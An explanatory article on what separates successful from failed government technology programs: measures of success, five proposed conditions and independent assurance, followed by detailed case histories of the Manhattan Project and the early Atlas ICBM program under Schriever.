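# Organizational conditions that separate successful from failed state technology programs

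## How success is judged and the five conditions said to produce it

A state technology program is an effort that a government funds and directs to build a new technical system, whoever builds it. Examples include the American atomic bomb project of the 1940s; HealthCare.gov, the website through which Americans buy health insurance; and Universal Credit, the British system for paying welfare benefits. Some of these programs deliver what their sponsors promised, while others deliver little after years of work and heavy spending. Auditors, scholars and former program heads tend to explain the difference by some version of five conditions: a measurable goal, insulated leadership, stable funding, in-house expertise and iterative delivery.

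Most programs involve the same parties. The sponsor is the department, military service or head of government that wants the system. It sets up a program office, the government team that holds the authority and budget for one program and manages its contractors. The contractors, usually private firms, do most of the building. The systems integrator makes the separately built parts work together. The program office can do this job itself or hire a firm. The US Army and the Coast Guard each hired large contractors to run a whole program, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Acquisition* (2009) describes the criticism that followed over cost overruns, delays and possible conflicts of interest.

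The legislature funds the program, in the United States usually one year at a time. *A Formula for Action* (1986), a report by the President's Blue Ribbon Commission on Defense Management, described program managers who had to win support for their program from at least four committees of Congress, and then do so again every year. The eventual users, such as soldiers or benefit claimants, have a role only if someone gives them one.

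### Four measures of success

Success is easiest to measure by comparing a program's actual cost and schedule with its baseline, which is the cost, schedule and scope that officials approved at the start. A cost overrun is the amount by which actual cost exceeds the baseline, usually given as a percentage of it. This figure reflects the quality of the first estimate as much as the quality of the management. In *Managing Megaprojects*, Groom and Armendariz (2021) name two distortions that matter most in very large public projects: optimism bias, where planners sincerely expect too much, and strategic misrepresentation, where they skew the numbers to win approval.

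Schedules have a further weakness, because a program office can leave an unrealistic date in place. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, examined 104 costly weapons programs in 2026. Several had set no new delivery date or were delaying important interim milestones, according to Army Times' *Pentagon's top new weapons programs are 12 years behind schedule* (2026). (The headline is itself a small lesson in measurement. Twelve years is GAO's average for the whole time it takes to deliver a capability, and a program that planned for twelve years and took twelve is not late at all.)

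Technical performance is a separate measure of whether the system does what the specification requires when tested. Project managers have long combined it with cost and schedule in what they call the iron triangle. Williams points out in *Project success* that the profession developed its methods on projects where it was fairly clear what to build and why. He gives two cases where the triangle is misleading. Austria completed the Zwentendorf nuclear power plant in four years, but a slim majority of voters then rejected starting it up in a 1978 referendum. Norway opened a torpedo battery inside a coastal cliff in 2004, on schedule and within budget, but its parliament closed it a week later because permanent torpedo batteries were obsolete.

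These projects failed on actual use, meaning that the intended users did not take up the system and rely on it. A nuclear deterrent counts as used when crews are on duty with a working weapon, even if they never fire it. GAO's *Weapon Systems Acquisition* (2026) describes a current example of failure. The US Army bought nearly 10,000 augmented-reality headsets in two versions, but they fell short of soldiers' needs, and the Army is sending them to storage.

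The broadest measure is worth to the public, meaning whether the benefits justify the money, given what else it could have bought. The Sydney Opera House was late and over budget, but few people would now call it a failure. Worth is also the hardest of the four measures to establish. Williams notes that some benefits, such as national security, may be impossible to measure, and governments often do not try. *Public project success as seen in a broad perspective* (2018), which draws on evaluations of 20 Norwegian infrastructure projects, begins by observing that rich countries rarely evaluate such projects after completion.

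A program can succeed on some measures and fail on others. In an invented example, a ministry approves a flood-warning network at $200 million over four years. The network must forecast river levels two days ahead, accurate to 20 centimeters. The contractor finishes on time and on budget, and the network passes every accuracy test. But the software in town emergency offices cannot read the format of the alerts, so duty officers keep telephoning the old regional forecasters. Two years later almost nobody uses the network, and towns evacuate no sooner than before. The program has succeeded on cost, schedule and technical performance but failed on use and public worth. If the program office had spent another year and $60 million reworking the alerts with the duty officers, it would have reported a 30 percent cost overrun but might have saved lives.

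### The five conditions as testable claims

The President's Blue Ribbon Commission produced an early list similar to the modern one. It drew on a study by the Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, of four commercial projects: the IBM 360 computer, the Boeing 767, an AT&T telephone switch and a Hughes communication satellite. Each was comparable to a major weapon system in size and complexity but took about half as long to develop. The commission found similar speed in a few military programs run under special streamlined rules, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles. It named six common features: clear command channels, stability, limited reporting, small high-quality staffs, communication with users, and prototyping and testing.

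To test any such feature, one compares programs of similar difficulty and checks whether those with the feature do better on at least one of the four measures than those without it. One also has to judge whether a program has the feature before knowing how the program ended, which is difficult. *Framework to review programmes* (2017), from the National Audit Office (NAO), Britain's public spending auditor, covers many of the same topics, including whether a program has strong leadership with the necessary authority, but almost any leadership looks weak after a failure. The table below lists signs that an outsider could look for in a program's early years.

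| Condition | Signs that a program has it | Signs that it lacks it |
|---|---|---|
| Measurable goal | A test, written down early, that would tell an outsider whether the system works | People who agree on the facts still disagree about whether the program is succeeding |
| Insulated leadership | One named head decides on design, staff and contracts, and has a short line to the top | Offices with no responsibility for the result can block the head's decisions |
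| Stable funding | A commitment over several years, which changes only for reasons connected with the program's progress | The head must win the budget afresh each year, and cuts come for unrelated reasons |
| In-house expertise | Government staff can write the specification and find faults in the contractor's work | The government learns of a problem only when the contractor reports it |
| Iterative delivery | Real users get a small working version early, and their experience changes the next one | Users first touch the system when it is complete |

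A measurable goal is supposed to settle arguments. When a program office must choose between an extra feature and an earlier delivery, a shared test gives it a reason to refuse the feature. Without one, the office keeps adding features. The commission called this goldplating and blamed it partly on a process in which users set requirements without enough advice from people who understood the cost.

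A program with a long specification still needs a goal. The commission found that specifications for major weapons typically ran to thousands of pages, and that competition encouraged bidders to improve their designs within the specification but discouraged them from departing from it. The original military need tended to be forgotten. Goals can also become outdated, and GAO warns that programs that fix their requirements years in advance risk delivering something obsolete. Some public goals are ambiguous or contested from the start, which *Success or failure*, an article on a public sector change project, raises as a problem for any scoring by goal attainment. The condition is therefore much easier to meet when the goal is a missile's range than when it is a better welfare system.

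Insulated leadership is meant to speed up work and make clear who is responsible. The commission described the typical military program manager as surrounded by advocates for reliability, small business, competition and other worthy causes. Each could demand changes, but none was responsible for the cost or the schedule. In the commercial projects, advocates for the same kinds of interests had to persuade the manager, who could turn them down, and only major unresolved disputes went to the chief executive. Congress moved in this direction with the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which created portfolio acquisition executives. These executives hold authority over the plans and budgets of a group of programs and can end the development of a capability. The obvious risk is that insulation can also protect a bad leader.

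One argument for stable funding is that managers who must constantly defend their budgets have less time to run their programs. Another is that it encourages honest, realistic estimates. In the commission's commercial model, the manager and the chief executive agree at the outset on performance, schedule and cost, and the chief executive backs the program as long as the manager keeps to the agreement. The commission wanted Congress to join such agreements by approving several years of funding at once for development and early production.

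GAO's more recent work, by contrast, faults a budget process that makes the Defense Department secure long-range commitments before anyone fully understands what a program will need. GAO's *Leading Practices* describes companies that reassess each product at least every six months and hold back the largest sums until they have validated a basic version. Steady funding can also prolong a failure. The Space Force spent more than $7 billion and over 13 years on a new ground control system for GPS satellites before terminating it in April 2026. The two positions partly agree, because the commission's support was conditional on the manager keeping to the baseline, and both reject funding that fluctuates for reasons unrelated to the work. They still differ on how much a government should promise at the start, and the commission's approach leaves more room for an expensive mistake.

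In-house expertise should protect the government from contractor dependence, which means being unable to judge or change a system without the firm that builds it. The risk begins with bidding. In the commission's account, the contract too often went to the most optimistic bidder, who expected to renegotiate later. A government with its own engineers has a better chance of spotting such a bid. Headcount is a poor measure of this ability. The Defense Department employed more than 165,000 people to manage its acquisitions in 1986, and the commission wanted fewer people of higher quality. The government also needs skill in setting contract terms. GAO found that the F-35 fighter program had paid hundreds of millions of dollars in fees meant to improve on-time delivery, under terms that let the contractor deliver up to 60 days late and still collect part of the fee.

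If iterative delivery works, it does so by exposing mistakes while they are still cheap to fix. Companies that GAO studied aim first for a minimum viable product, a version with just enough capability for customers to see its value, and add the rest later. The opposite practice, concurrency, is starting production and construction before finishing development and testing. The US Navy took up contract options worth over $3.4 billion to build six frigates before completing the ship's basic and functional design, and in November 2025 it announced that it was stopping work on four of them.

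Producing several versions is not enough to meet the condition. The Army's headsets went through three versions in eight years, yet the Army still bought thousands that did not suit soldiers. Some systems, such as bombs, have no useful small version, so their builders have to learn from prototypes and component tests, or from parallel development, which means funding two or more rival technical routes at once.

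### Independent assurance, a sixth candidate

None of the five conditions guarantees that anyone will tell the sponsor bad news. Auditors therefore often propose a sixth, independent assurance, which NAO (2012) defines as an independent assessment of whether the elements needed for successful delivery are in place. It often takes the form of gate reviews, in which outsiders examine a program at a set decision point before it can proceed. A reviewer who did not write the program's estimate, and whose career does not depend on its approval, has less reason to be optimistic.

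Assurance is hard to reconcile with insulated leadership. The commission's model manager reports only to the chief executive, and then mainly about departures from the plan. Every outside review takes up staff time, and a reviewer who can demand changes is one more person whose permission the manager needs. The NAO recognized this problem in 2010, when *Assurance for high risk projects* called for a mandatory assurance system for such projects but also asked that it minimize the burden on them. The commission's remedy was a red team, a group inside the program office that looks for pitfalls. But a red team works for the manager whose judgment it questions, so it can do little if the manager prefers not to listen.

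A workable compromise would give reviewers full access to the program and let them advise the sponsor to stop it at a review gate, but leave the design to the program head between gates. Weak evidence can still mislead the reviewers. GAO describes weapons programs that appear to be on track because they passed their early milestones on paperwork and optimistic assumptions.

### What famous cases can and cannot show

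Much of the support for the five conditions comes from well-known programs, and the way programs become well known distorts the evidence. Jerker Denrell described this problem among companies in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management*. Firms that take large risks tend to do either very well or very badly, and those that do badly close or change course. As Stanford Graduate School of Business (2004) summarizes his argument, anyone who looks only at the successful firms will find that they took risks and conclude that risk-taking leads to success.

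The same arithmetic applies to governments. In a hypothetical set of 200 programs, 100 have an insulated head, and 10 of those succeed greatly while 90 collapse. Ordinary committees run the other 100, which are all mediocre. Every great success then has an insulated head, but a new program with one has only a 1 in 10 chance of great success. The commission acknowledged that it looked for success stories, and a later GAO study of government computer systems also began with seven that officials considered successful.

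Failed public programs are better documented than failed firms because auditors write about them. But observers may judge successes and failures by different standards. Williams cites research by Chipulu and colleagues, who found that people tend to look at what a project achieved when they call it a success and at how efficiently it ran when they call it a failure. A famous success and a famous failure may therefore differ partly in which measure people applied.

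Another difficulty is that the best-known cases had unusual goals. The historian Alex Wellerstein (2013) observed that almost every week somebody called for a new Manhattan Project, for causes from cancer to nutritional supplements. Grossman, in *The Apollo fallacy and its effect on US energy policy*, argues that the Moon program had to demonstrate engineering prowess, whereas a new energy technology has to succeed in the marketplace, and that several energy programs modeled on Apollo failed at high cost. Apollo could succeed on technical performance, one of the four measures, without having to win over millions of customers.

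Case studies are still useful because they can show how a condition affects a program, including who made a decision, how long it took, and what would have happened if another office could have blocked it. They can also refute claims that are too strong. For example, one clear success without stable funding would disprove the claim that every program needs it, and one failure with stable funding would disprove the claim that it is enough. Estimating how much a condition improves the odds of success also requires studying ordinary programs, including forgotten ones.

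## The Manhattan Project, 1942–1946

The Manhattan Project was the American program that built the first atomic bombs between 1942 and 1946. People still propose programs like it. In November 2024, a US commission recommended one for artificial general intelligence. Chessen and Martell (2025) rejected the idea in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*.

The bomb depends on fission, in which a neutron splits a heavy atom. Each split releases energy and more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. Uranium-235 can sustain an explosive chain reaction, but it makes up only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium, and chemical methods cannot separate it from the uranium-238 that makes up nearly all the rest. The other candidate was plutonium, an element that Glenn Seaborg identified at Berkeley in 1941, which forms from uranium-238 inside a reactor. The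 project had to produce enough of one material or the other, in factories of a kind nobody had built before, and design a weapon around it.

### From a science office to the Army

President Franklin Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee in October 1939, after Albert Einstein warned him that Germany might be working on a bomb. The government's first funding, in February 1940, was $6,000. *The Manhattan Project*, the Energy Department's official history (Gosling, 2010), describes how the science administrator Vannevar Bush turned this into a serious effort. In June 1940 Bush won Roosevelt's approval for a national committee on defense research in a meeting of less than ten minutes. A year later he became director of a stronger body, the Office of Scientific Research and Development, where he reported directly to the president and could use the prestige of the White House in dealing with other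 agencies.

Roosevelt committed to the bomb in stages. In October 1941 he told Bush to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, but not to begin production without further permission. A British study had recently estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in about two years. On December 18, eleven days after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Bush's uranium section met to discuss an all-out effort. James Conant, the president of Harvard and head of Bush's advisory committee, said that only the military value of a bomb could justify such an effort and that all attention must go to the bomb. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the physicist Henry Smyth's official 1945 account, describes the meeting.

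In mid-1942 Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to take over engineering, procurement and construction. The Corps received about $54 million of the proposed 1943 budget, and Bush's office kept about $30 million for university research and pilot plants. The Army called its new organization the Manhattan Engineer District. Its first head, Colonel James Marshall, was cautious and put off buying a good site in Tennessee despite pressure from the scientists. Nobody had the authority to settle disputes between the scientists and the Army.

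On September 17, 1942, the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer whose previous work included the Pentagon, in command of the project. Within two days he moved to obtain the Tennessee site and secured a higher priority rating for scarce materials and labor. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *James B. Conant's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Conant describes the top rating, AAA, as one of the project's turning points. According to *Book Summaries*, an anonymous online digest of Groves's memoir, Groves won the AAA rating by threatening to recommend that the government abandon the project.

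The Military Policy Committee oversaw Groves and had one representative each from the Army, the Navy and Bush's office. A higher group, which included the vice president, the secretary of war and the Army chief of staff, kept control of broad policy and had direct access to Roosevelt.

Groves's biographer, Norris, thinks that without Groves the project might have failed and would certainly have taken longer. The change from Marshall to Groves is reasonable evidence for this, because the pace picked up within days while the goal and the scientists stayed the same. But Bush set up the Military Policy Committee at about the same time, partly to give scientists better access to decisions, so Groves's personal contribution is hard to separate from the authority of his post.

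Congress knew very little about the project. Bush warned Roosevelt that defending it before an appropriations committee would ruin its secrecy. The early money therefore came from special funds that the president could spend at his discretion, as Wellerstein recounts. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting sites. In February 1944, congressional leaders gave the War Department what amounted to a blank check, according to Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). As long as Groves had the White House behind him, he could count on the money and spend his time running the project instead of defending its budget.

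### Officers, universities and firms

The Army acquired land, signed contracts and built whole towns for the workers. University laboratories did the research and for a time competed with one another. Columbia and Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley worked on different methods of separating uranium, while Arthur Compton's laboratory in Chicago studied the pile. In spring 1943 the project opened an isolated laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, where J. Robert Oppenheimer directed the design of the bomb.

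Industrial firms built and ran the factories. At Lawrence's separation plant, for example, Stone & Webster handled design and construction, Tennessee Eastman operated the plant, and Westinghouse and General Electric were among the equipment makers. Lawrence's laboratory supplied experimental data and kept proposing improvements.

The chemical company DuPont took on plutonium production reluctantly, after Groves appealed to its managers' patriotism. Before agreeing, they told him that nobody yet knew whether a chain reaction would work and that mass production by 1945 was unlikely even under the best circumstances. The Chicago scientists were disappointed that a private firm would build and operate the plants they had hoped to control.

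Groves had the final say on most matters, but he took technical advice from people with different interests. In November 1942 he asked Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and three DuPont representatives to review all the routes. The Lewis committee put Columbia's method first. It recommended only a small version of Lawrence's plant because it doubted that Lawrence could produce a militarily useful amount of uranium-235. Conant disagreed because he thought Lawrence's method was the only one that might yield a uranium bomb in 1944. The two sides compromised on the size of the plant.

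The reviewers were too optimistic about Columbia's method, which did not start production for another two years, and too pessimistic about Lawrence's, which became the last stage of uranium production. The government could dispute the review because Bush's office had its own scientists. An agency that could consult only its contractors would probably have had to accept it.

### Rival routes to the same material

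In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how accurately they could estimate the amount of material a bomb needed. He expected an error of 25 or 50 percent. They said their estimate was probably right within a factor of ten, so 100 pounds could mean anything from 10 to 1,000. Groves compared himself to a caterer who must be ready for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests. In *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Lenfle (2011) uses this exchange to show why the project could not plan its factories in the usual way.

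Choosing a single method was just as difficult. Conant told Bush in May 1942 that the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseeable delays could put one six months or a year behind another. Dropping some of them at that point might mean unknowingly "betting on the slower horse." Bush's section leaders recommended pursuing all four processes then under consideration, regardless of cost, and the project later added a fifth.

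| Route | How it works | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Electromagnetic separation (Y-12 plant, Oak Ridge, Tennessee) | A magnet bends a stream of uranium atoms, and the lighter ones bend more | The first four units ran together in April 1944, four months late; the plant became the final stage |
| Gaseous diffusion (K-25 plant, Oak Ridge) | Uranium gas passes through thousands of porous barriers, and the lighter molecules get through more easily | Production began in January 1945 after long trouble with the barrier; the plant became the middle stage |
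| Liquid thermal diffusion (S-50 plant, Oak Ridge) | Liquid fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter uranium gathers near the hot wall and rises | Bush and Conant passed it over in 1942; Groves added it in 1944 as the first stage |
| Centrifuge | A spinning cylinder throws the heavier uranium outward | The Military Policy Committee canceled it in November 1942 because parts kept failing |
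| Plutonium (Hanford, Washington) | A pile turns uranium-238 into plutonium, which chemists then extract | It supplied the second type of bomb |

The project also overlapped research and construction on a scale that later auditors would find alarming. Gaseous diffusion, the electromagnetic method and the pile all moved toward full-scale plants while research continued. On December 1, 1942, Groves told DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The physicist Enrico Fermi achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction in Chicago the next day.

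This haste led to equipment failures at Y-12. In January 1943 Groves stunned the contractors by demanding the first unit by July, although the design of its tanks was still changing. When the unit started up that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed and the magnet coils shorted out because of rust and sediment in the cooling oil. A pilot plant might have exposed these faults earlier. Groves shut the unit down in December and sent the coils back to the manufacturer. The second unit did little better, and by the end of February 1944 it had produced only about 200 grams of uranium, of which 12 percent was uranium-235.

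Wellerstein estimates that the factories at Oak Ridge and Hanford accounted for around 80 percent of total spending, or roughly $1.6 billion out of $2 billion, and Los Alamos for 4 percent, or about $80 million. Continuing work on a second bomb design was therefore fairly cheap, but maintaining a second source of fissile material meant building another industry. Materials were also limited. The magnets at Y-12 needed so much copper that the Army borrowed almost 15,000 tons of silver from the Treasury as a substitute.

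By spring 1944 neither uranium plant could supply enough material alone. The solution came from outside the project, from the physicist Philip Abelson, who had been working on thermal diffusion for the Navy, which was interested in nuclear power for submarines. Roosevelt had excluded the Navy from the bomb program, and Groves was not up to date on Abelson's progress when Oppenheimer wrote to him about it. (Gosling dates the letter to April 1944, while Lenfle puts the suggestion in June.) Oppenheimer proposed using Abelson's process to enrich uranium slightly before feeding it into the other plants. Groves gave a contractor ninety days to get a plant running with 2,142 columns, compared with 100 in Abelson's own plant.

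Operators first sent the slightly enriched uranium from S-50 straight to Y-12. A production committee then worked out that the best order was S-50, K-25 and Y-12, and K-25's performance confirmed this in April 1945. Lenfle points out that operators could connect the plants without redesigning each one because they all made the same product at different levels of enrichment. Two aircraft designs, for example, would not fit together this way.

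Lenfle treats the methods as purely competing until mid-1944, when the crisis led managers to combine them. Gosling's history suggests a more gradual change. In late summer 1943, the project reduced K-25's role to making partly enriched feed for Y-12, under a new strategy of combining methods. Either way, the managers first funded the plants as rivals and later found a better use for them.

### The failure of the plutonium gun

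Los Alamos began with two designs for a fission bomb. In the gun design, conventional explosive fires one piece of uranium or plutonium into another, forming a mass large enough for an explosive chain reaction. The laboratory gave this design top priority because it built on long experience with artillery, and most of the work went into a plutonium version. Plutonium was less familiar than uranium, and the staff expected a gun that worked with plutonium to need only minor changes for uranium. Oppenheimer also assigned a small group to implosion, in which explosives around a plutonium core crush it inward. A still smaller group studied a fusion weapon, which Oppenheimer did not expect to be ready during the war.

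The scientists knew the gun could fail if atoms split spontaneously too often. The neutrons released would start a chain reaction before the two pieces had fully met, and the bomb would fizzle. At first they could not measure this danger properly, because they had only microscopic quantities of plutonium from the Berkeley cyclotron, a particle accelerator. In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium, from the prototype at Oak Ridge. It fissioned spontaneously at five times the rate of the cyclotron plutonium.

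Further measurements through July confirmed the result, which meant that the plutonium gun would never work and the project risked losing everything it had spent on plutonium. The uranium gun looked sound, but the Oak Ridge plants were not delivering enough uranium for it. In Lenfle's account, the project therefore lacked a usable combination of material and bomb design.

Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within two weeks. The uranium gun had become a fairly routine engineering job, which freed people to work on implosion, and he set up new committees to coordinate them. He also kept open the option of returning to the plutonium gun, because the measurements were new and their interpretation might still be wrong. On July 18 he wrote to Groves that the laboratory should immediately stop purifying plutonium for the gun, but in a way that would let the work resume within the next month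 with no more than a month lost.

Implosion required hydrodynamics, which the laboratory's nuclear physicists knew less well than their own field. The core had to collapse with almost perfect symmetry, which nobody had achieved before. Different groups worked in parallel on the shaped explosive charges, the device that supplied the first neutrons, and the electronics that fired the detonators simultaneously. They often used several overlapping methods on one problem. The laboratory froze the design around the end of February 1945, and Oppenheimer created another committee to oversee its completion.

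So much uncertainty remained about the implosion design that Oppenheimer asked for a full test. Groves was reluctant because of the cost, but he agreed. On July 16, 1945, the device exploded in the New Mexico desert with a force of about 20,000 tons of TNT. The United States dropped a uranium gun bomb on Hiroshima on August 6 and a plutonium implosion bomb on Nagasaki on August 9.

The goal did not change in July 1944, which probably made it easier to change the mechanism. Groves and Oppenheimer had promised a usable bomb, and neither needed a legislature or another department to approve a different design. But their authority to act quickly would have achieved little without the small implosion group, which had been at work since 1943 and had already benefited from important suggestions by the mathematician John von Neumann. If the laboratory had saved money by backing only its favorite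 design, Oppenheimer would have had to start implosion research from nothing, a year before the war ended.

### Flexibility or control

Lenfle and Loch argue in *Lost Roots* that the Manhattan Project worked quite differently from what project management now teaches, although textbooks often name it as a founding example of the discipline. Managers are now taught to define the system at the outset and then work in phases separated by decision gates. In Lenfle and Loch's account, the bomb makers' mission was beyond what anyone could do at the time, and the solution had to emerge from parallel trials and repeated trial and error. The emphasis on control came in the 1960s, when Robert McNamara's reforms at the Defense Department shaped professional standards. Acquisition Talk's *The Manhattan Project did not follow so-called "best practices" for management* (2020) quotes their description of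 experienced project managers reacting with distaste when they hear in seminars how the project really worked.

The events of 1944 support this reading. A plan that fixed the design in 1943 would have chosen the wrong one, and a plan that limited uranium production to the approved methods would have left out S-50. In *Experimenting in the Unknown* (2019), Gillier and Lenfle found that theory and experiment interacted so closely that it was nearly impossible to tell which came first.

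The Manhattan Project also had some features of phased control. Roosevelt authorized research in 1941 but held back production until he had seen more evidence. The meetings of November and December 1942 worked much like a gate review, since outsiders inspected the rival methods and the managers canceled one of them. Groves also imposed strict deadlines and froze designs while the scientists could still see improvements, as he did with Y-12 in March 1943. The project combined firm control over dates and construction with unusual freedom to change the technical approach.

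This flexibility was also expensive. Lenfle traces the theory of parallel development to economists at the RAND Corporation, including Richard Nelson, who used the bomb as an example in 1959. Nelson's argument depended on preliminary studies being cheap compared with full development, so that a manager could fund several, learn which was best and then commit to it. RAND's researchers also concluded that the value of extra attempts fell quickly after three or four. Groves had gone well beyond what they later advised, paying for full-scale factories before he knew which would work. Nelson thought parallel efforts suited cases where knowledge was poor and there was too little time to try one method after another. Without the deadline, he would have recommended more background research first. The project is also a single case, so its success does not show how often such a gamble works.

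### The project on the five conditions

By the estimate Stine uses, the project cost $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or about $22 billion in 2008 dollars. In its peak year, it accounted for 0.4 percent of national output and 1 percent of federal spending. Wellerstein puts peak employment at around 125,000 in June 1944, or nearly one in every thousand Americans.

The size of the cost overrun depends on the baseline. Stine gives an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, which would make the overrun nearly 1,400 percent, although the final figure covers two more years. Against the $400 million that Bush suggested to Roosevelt in December 1942, the overrun was 450 percent. The project came much closer to meeting its schedule. Bush said in the same month that bombs might be ready in the first half of 1945, and the test took place sixteen days after the end of June. The weapon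 worked and the military used it. Its value to the public is less clear, since scholars still dispute both its role in Japan's surrender and the morality of using it on cities.

Of the five conditions, the one the project met most clearly was having a measurable goal. An explosion would show whether the bomb worked, and Groves judged every decision by whether it brought a usable weapon sooner. But Wellerstein describes how the program's purpose shifted, with little discussion, from deterring a German bomb to preparing to use one on Japan. The clear technical goal kept the builders focused but did not make anyone reconsider why they were building the bomb.

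The project's leadership was also highly insulated, which had drawbacks. Insulation let Groves commit hundreds of millions of dollars to untested processes without public argument, but it also kept him ignorant of Abelson's work, which survived because the Navy funded it separately. When Chicago scientists tried to open a discussion about using the bomb, the people in power never took their proposals seriously.

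Funding rose whenever the work became harder. Groves exceeded every early cost estimate and still kept his support, unlike a manager under the Blue Ribbon Commission's model.

The Manhattan Project partly met the condition of in-house expertise. Many of the people with the technical judgment worked for universities, so the project falls short of a strict definition that requires government employees. But Bush's office and the Army could call on scientists who understood the work and did not depend on the industrial contractors. These scientists, along with Groves and Oppenheimer, who were among the few people to see the whole effort, let the government act as its own systems integrator.

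The project did not meet the usual condition of iterative delivery, because a small version of the bomb would not have been useful. The builders learned instead from the Chicago pile, laboratory experiments and the Trinity test.

The war made several of these conditions possible, and organizational design could not have created them. Because of the war, DuPont accepted work it did not want, the project had first claim on materials, and several Nobel Prize winners joined its laboratories. Congress was also willing to pay for something its members could not inspect. Lenfle and Loch (2017), in *Has Megaproject management lost its way*, concede that some of the old methods may not work today, because projects that served a national priority had fewer competing interests to satisfy. They still think modern managers could borrow some of the techniques.

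The fear of a German bomb that drove the project was largely mistaken. Germany had explored the idea but never committed the resources to build one. After the war, the American nuclear program languished until the late 1940s, even though it had inherited working factories and a proven design. Wellerstein blames wartime haste and secrecy, which had left the country without a policy for atomic energy, but the loss of an urgent deadline probably contributed too.

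## The Air Force ballistic missile program and its modern successor

An intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) is a rocket that carries a warhead through space to a target thousands of miles away. The US Air Force built its first ICBMs, Atlas and Titan, in the 1950s using several of the Manhattan Project's methods, but in peacetime, when a program head could no longer rely on Congress to pay without asking questions. The Air Force is now developing Sentinel for the same mission, and by July 2024 its estimated cost had risen 81 percent above the baseline.

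### A lighter warhead and a separate office

Convair, an aircraft maker, began work on the Atlas missile in January 1946, but the Air Force gave priority to bombers and later to jet fighters. Interest in missiles grew after the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and the United States developed thermonuclear weapons. Johnson's *The Secret of Apollo* describes how Bernard Schriever, an Air Force planner, learned of the American thermonuclear tests in March 1953 and within days went to see the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann predicted that powerful warheads would soon be small enough for a missile to carry.

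Trevor Gardner, an assistant to the secretary of the Air Force, helped set up the Teapot Committee, a group of scientists led by von Neumann. In February 1954 the committee recommended developing ICBMs as fast as the technology allowed. It also called for a new agency in which unusually capable scientists and engineers would control the whole program.

A more powerful warhead made the missile easier to build, because it could miss by more and still destroy its target. The distance at which a blast wrecks buildings grows roughly with the cube root of its explosive power. A one-megaton warhead has about fifty times the power of the Trinity device, so it wrecks buildings about 3.7 times as far away.

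Engineers on the program later found that a blunt nose cone could weigh 3,500 pounds instead of 7,000. This cut the required weight of the whole missile from 460,000 pounds to 240,000 and the number of engines from five to three. Each pound saved in the nose cone took about 63 pounds off the missile. The specification became much easier to meet without any change to the mission.

In May 1954 the Air Force made Atlas its highest research and development priority. It set up an office, the Western Development Division, in a vacant church building near Los Angeles airport, and Schriever took command on August 2. He could take almost anyone he wanted from the rest of the service. In *High Velocity Outcomes*, Holwitt tells of a major from Ohio whom Schriever stopped in a Baltimore stairwell and told to report to California. The major's official orders were waiting when he got home.

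### The Gillette procedures

Schriever had less freedom with money. In October 1954 he asked for a small budget to avoid defending the full cost before he had a plan. He and his staff also considered hiding the program's money across several other budgets, but the sums were too large. He and Gardner sought political support instead. They briefed President Eisenhower in July 1955, and he made ICBMs the nation's top defense priority.

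Schriever then showed Gardner the approval process for building the missile test facilities, which required 38 approvals or concurrences from the Air Force and the Defense Department. The secretary of the Air Force asked the two men to suggest changes. They formed a study group under Hyde Gillette, a Defense Department budget official. Schriever later admitted filling it with people who "would come up with the right answers." The secretary of defense approved the group's recommendations on November 8, 1955.

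Air & Space Forces Magazine's *USAF's Missile Program* (1964) reports that five assistant secretaries of defense and the Budget Bureau had each required a separate justification until a single committee under the deputy secretary of defense replaced them. The secretary of the Air Force chaired a second committee within his own service, and only these two committees could review the missile budget.

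The procedures also removed delays in construction and contracting. Under the normal rules, it took at least eighteen months to secure money for a new military building. The program now included missile construction in its annual plan and received a lump sum for it, and Congress and the Budget Bureau reviewed the spending afterward. The contracting office could issue letter contracts of any size, which let firms start work before agreeing on a price. By 1958 the time needed to arrange industrial facilities had fallen from 251 days to 43, according to Johnson.

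Johnson counts one approval of one document each year under the new system. That figure is not quite comparable with the earlier 38, because the 38 applied to test facilities and the annual plan still went through two committees. But Schriever did have more authority than earlier project managers. They had drawn money from several budgets and justified each one separately, whereas he controlled both the technical work and its funding. Other Air Force commands had to support him and could no longer change or delay the program. However, Gardner did not manage to separate the missile budget completely from the rest of the Air Force budget.

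Schriever won this independence partly because his rivals did not much want the program. One of his colonels recalled that the operational commands saw the ballistic missile mainly as a psychological weapon, so few fought for control of it. A program that threatened an established part of the service would probably have met more resistance.

Few outsiders could now spot problems, and Schriever relied on his own staff to report them. He held a day-long review of the program every month. Holwitt quotes him warning the staff, "I will fire you if you don't give me the bad news."

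### Hiring an architect

Atlas needed a systems engineer, an organization that would set the specifications for the whole missile and settle conflicts between its parts. On aircraft such as the B-52 bomber, the Air Force left this job to the prime contractor, which also built the airframe. Convair expected the same arrangement for Atlas. Schriever instead chose the Ramo-Wooldridge Corporation, a new company founded by two former Hughes Aircraft managers.

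Schriever and his superiors chose Ramo-Wooldridge for several reasons. Convair insisted on doing the guidance and electronics itself, despite having little experience with either. The scientists who advised Schriever thought the aircraft industry was weak in the physics that missiles required. Ramo-Wooldridge had few other contracts and no factories, so the Air Force could direct it more easily. It was also free of civil service rules, which helped it hire scientists. The company soon helped produce a lighter nose cone, which convinced Schriever and his superiors that they had chosen well.

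Ramo-Wooldridge, however, had managed the daily work of the Teapot Committee, which recommended the kind of technical direction the company then supplied, and Simon Ramo was an old friend of Gardner's. The company also advised the boards that selected the other contractors. Johnson calls this a serious and possibly illegal departure from the rules, which reserved such decisions for government officials.

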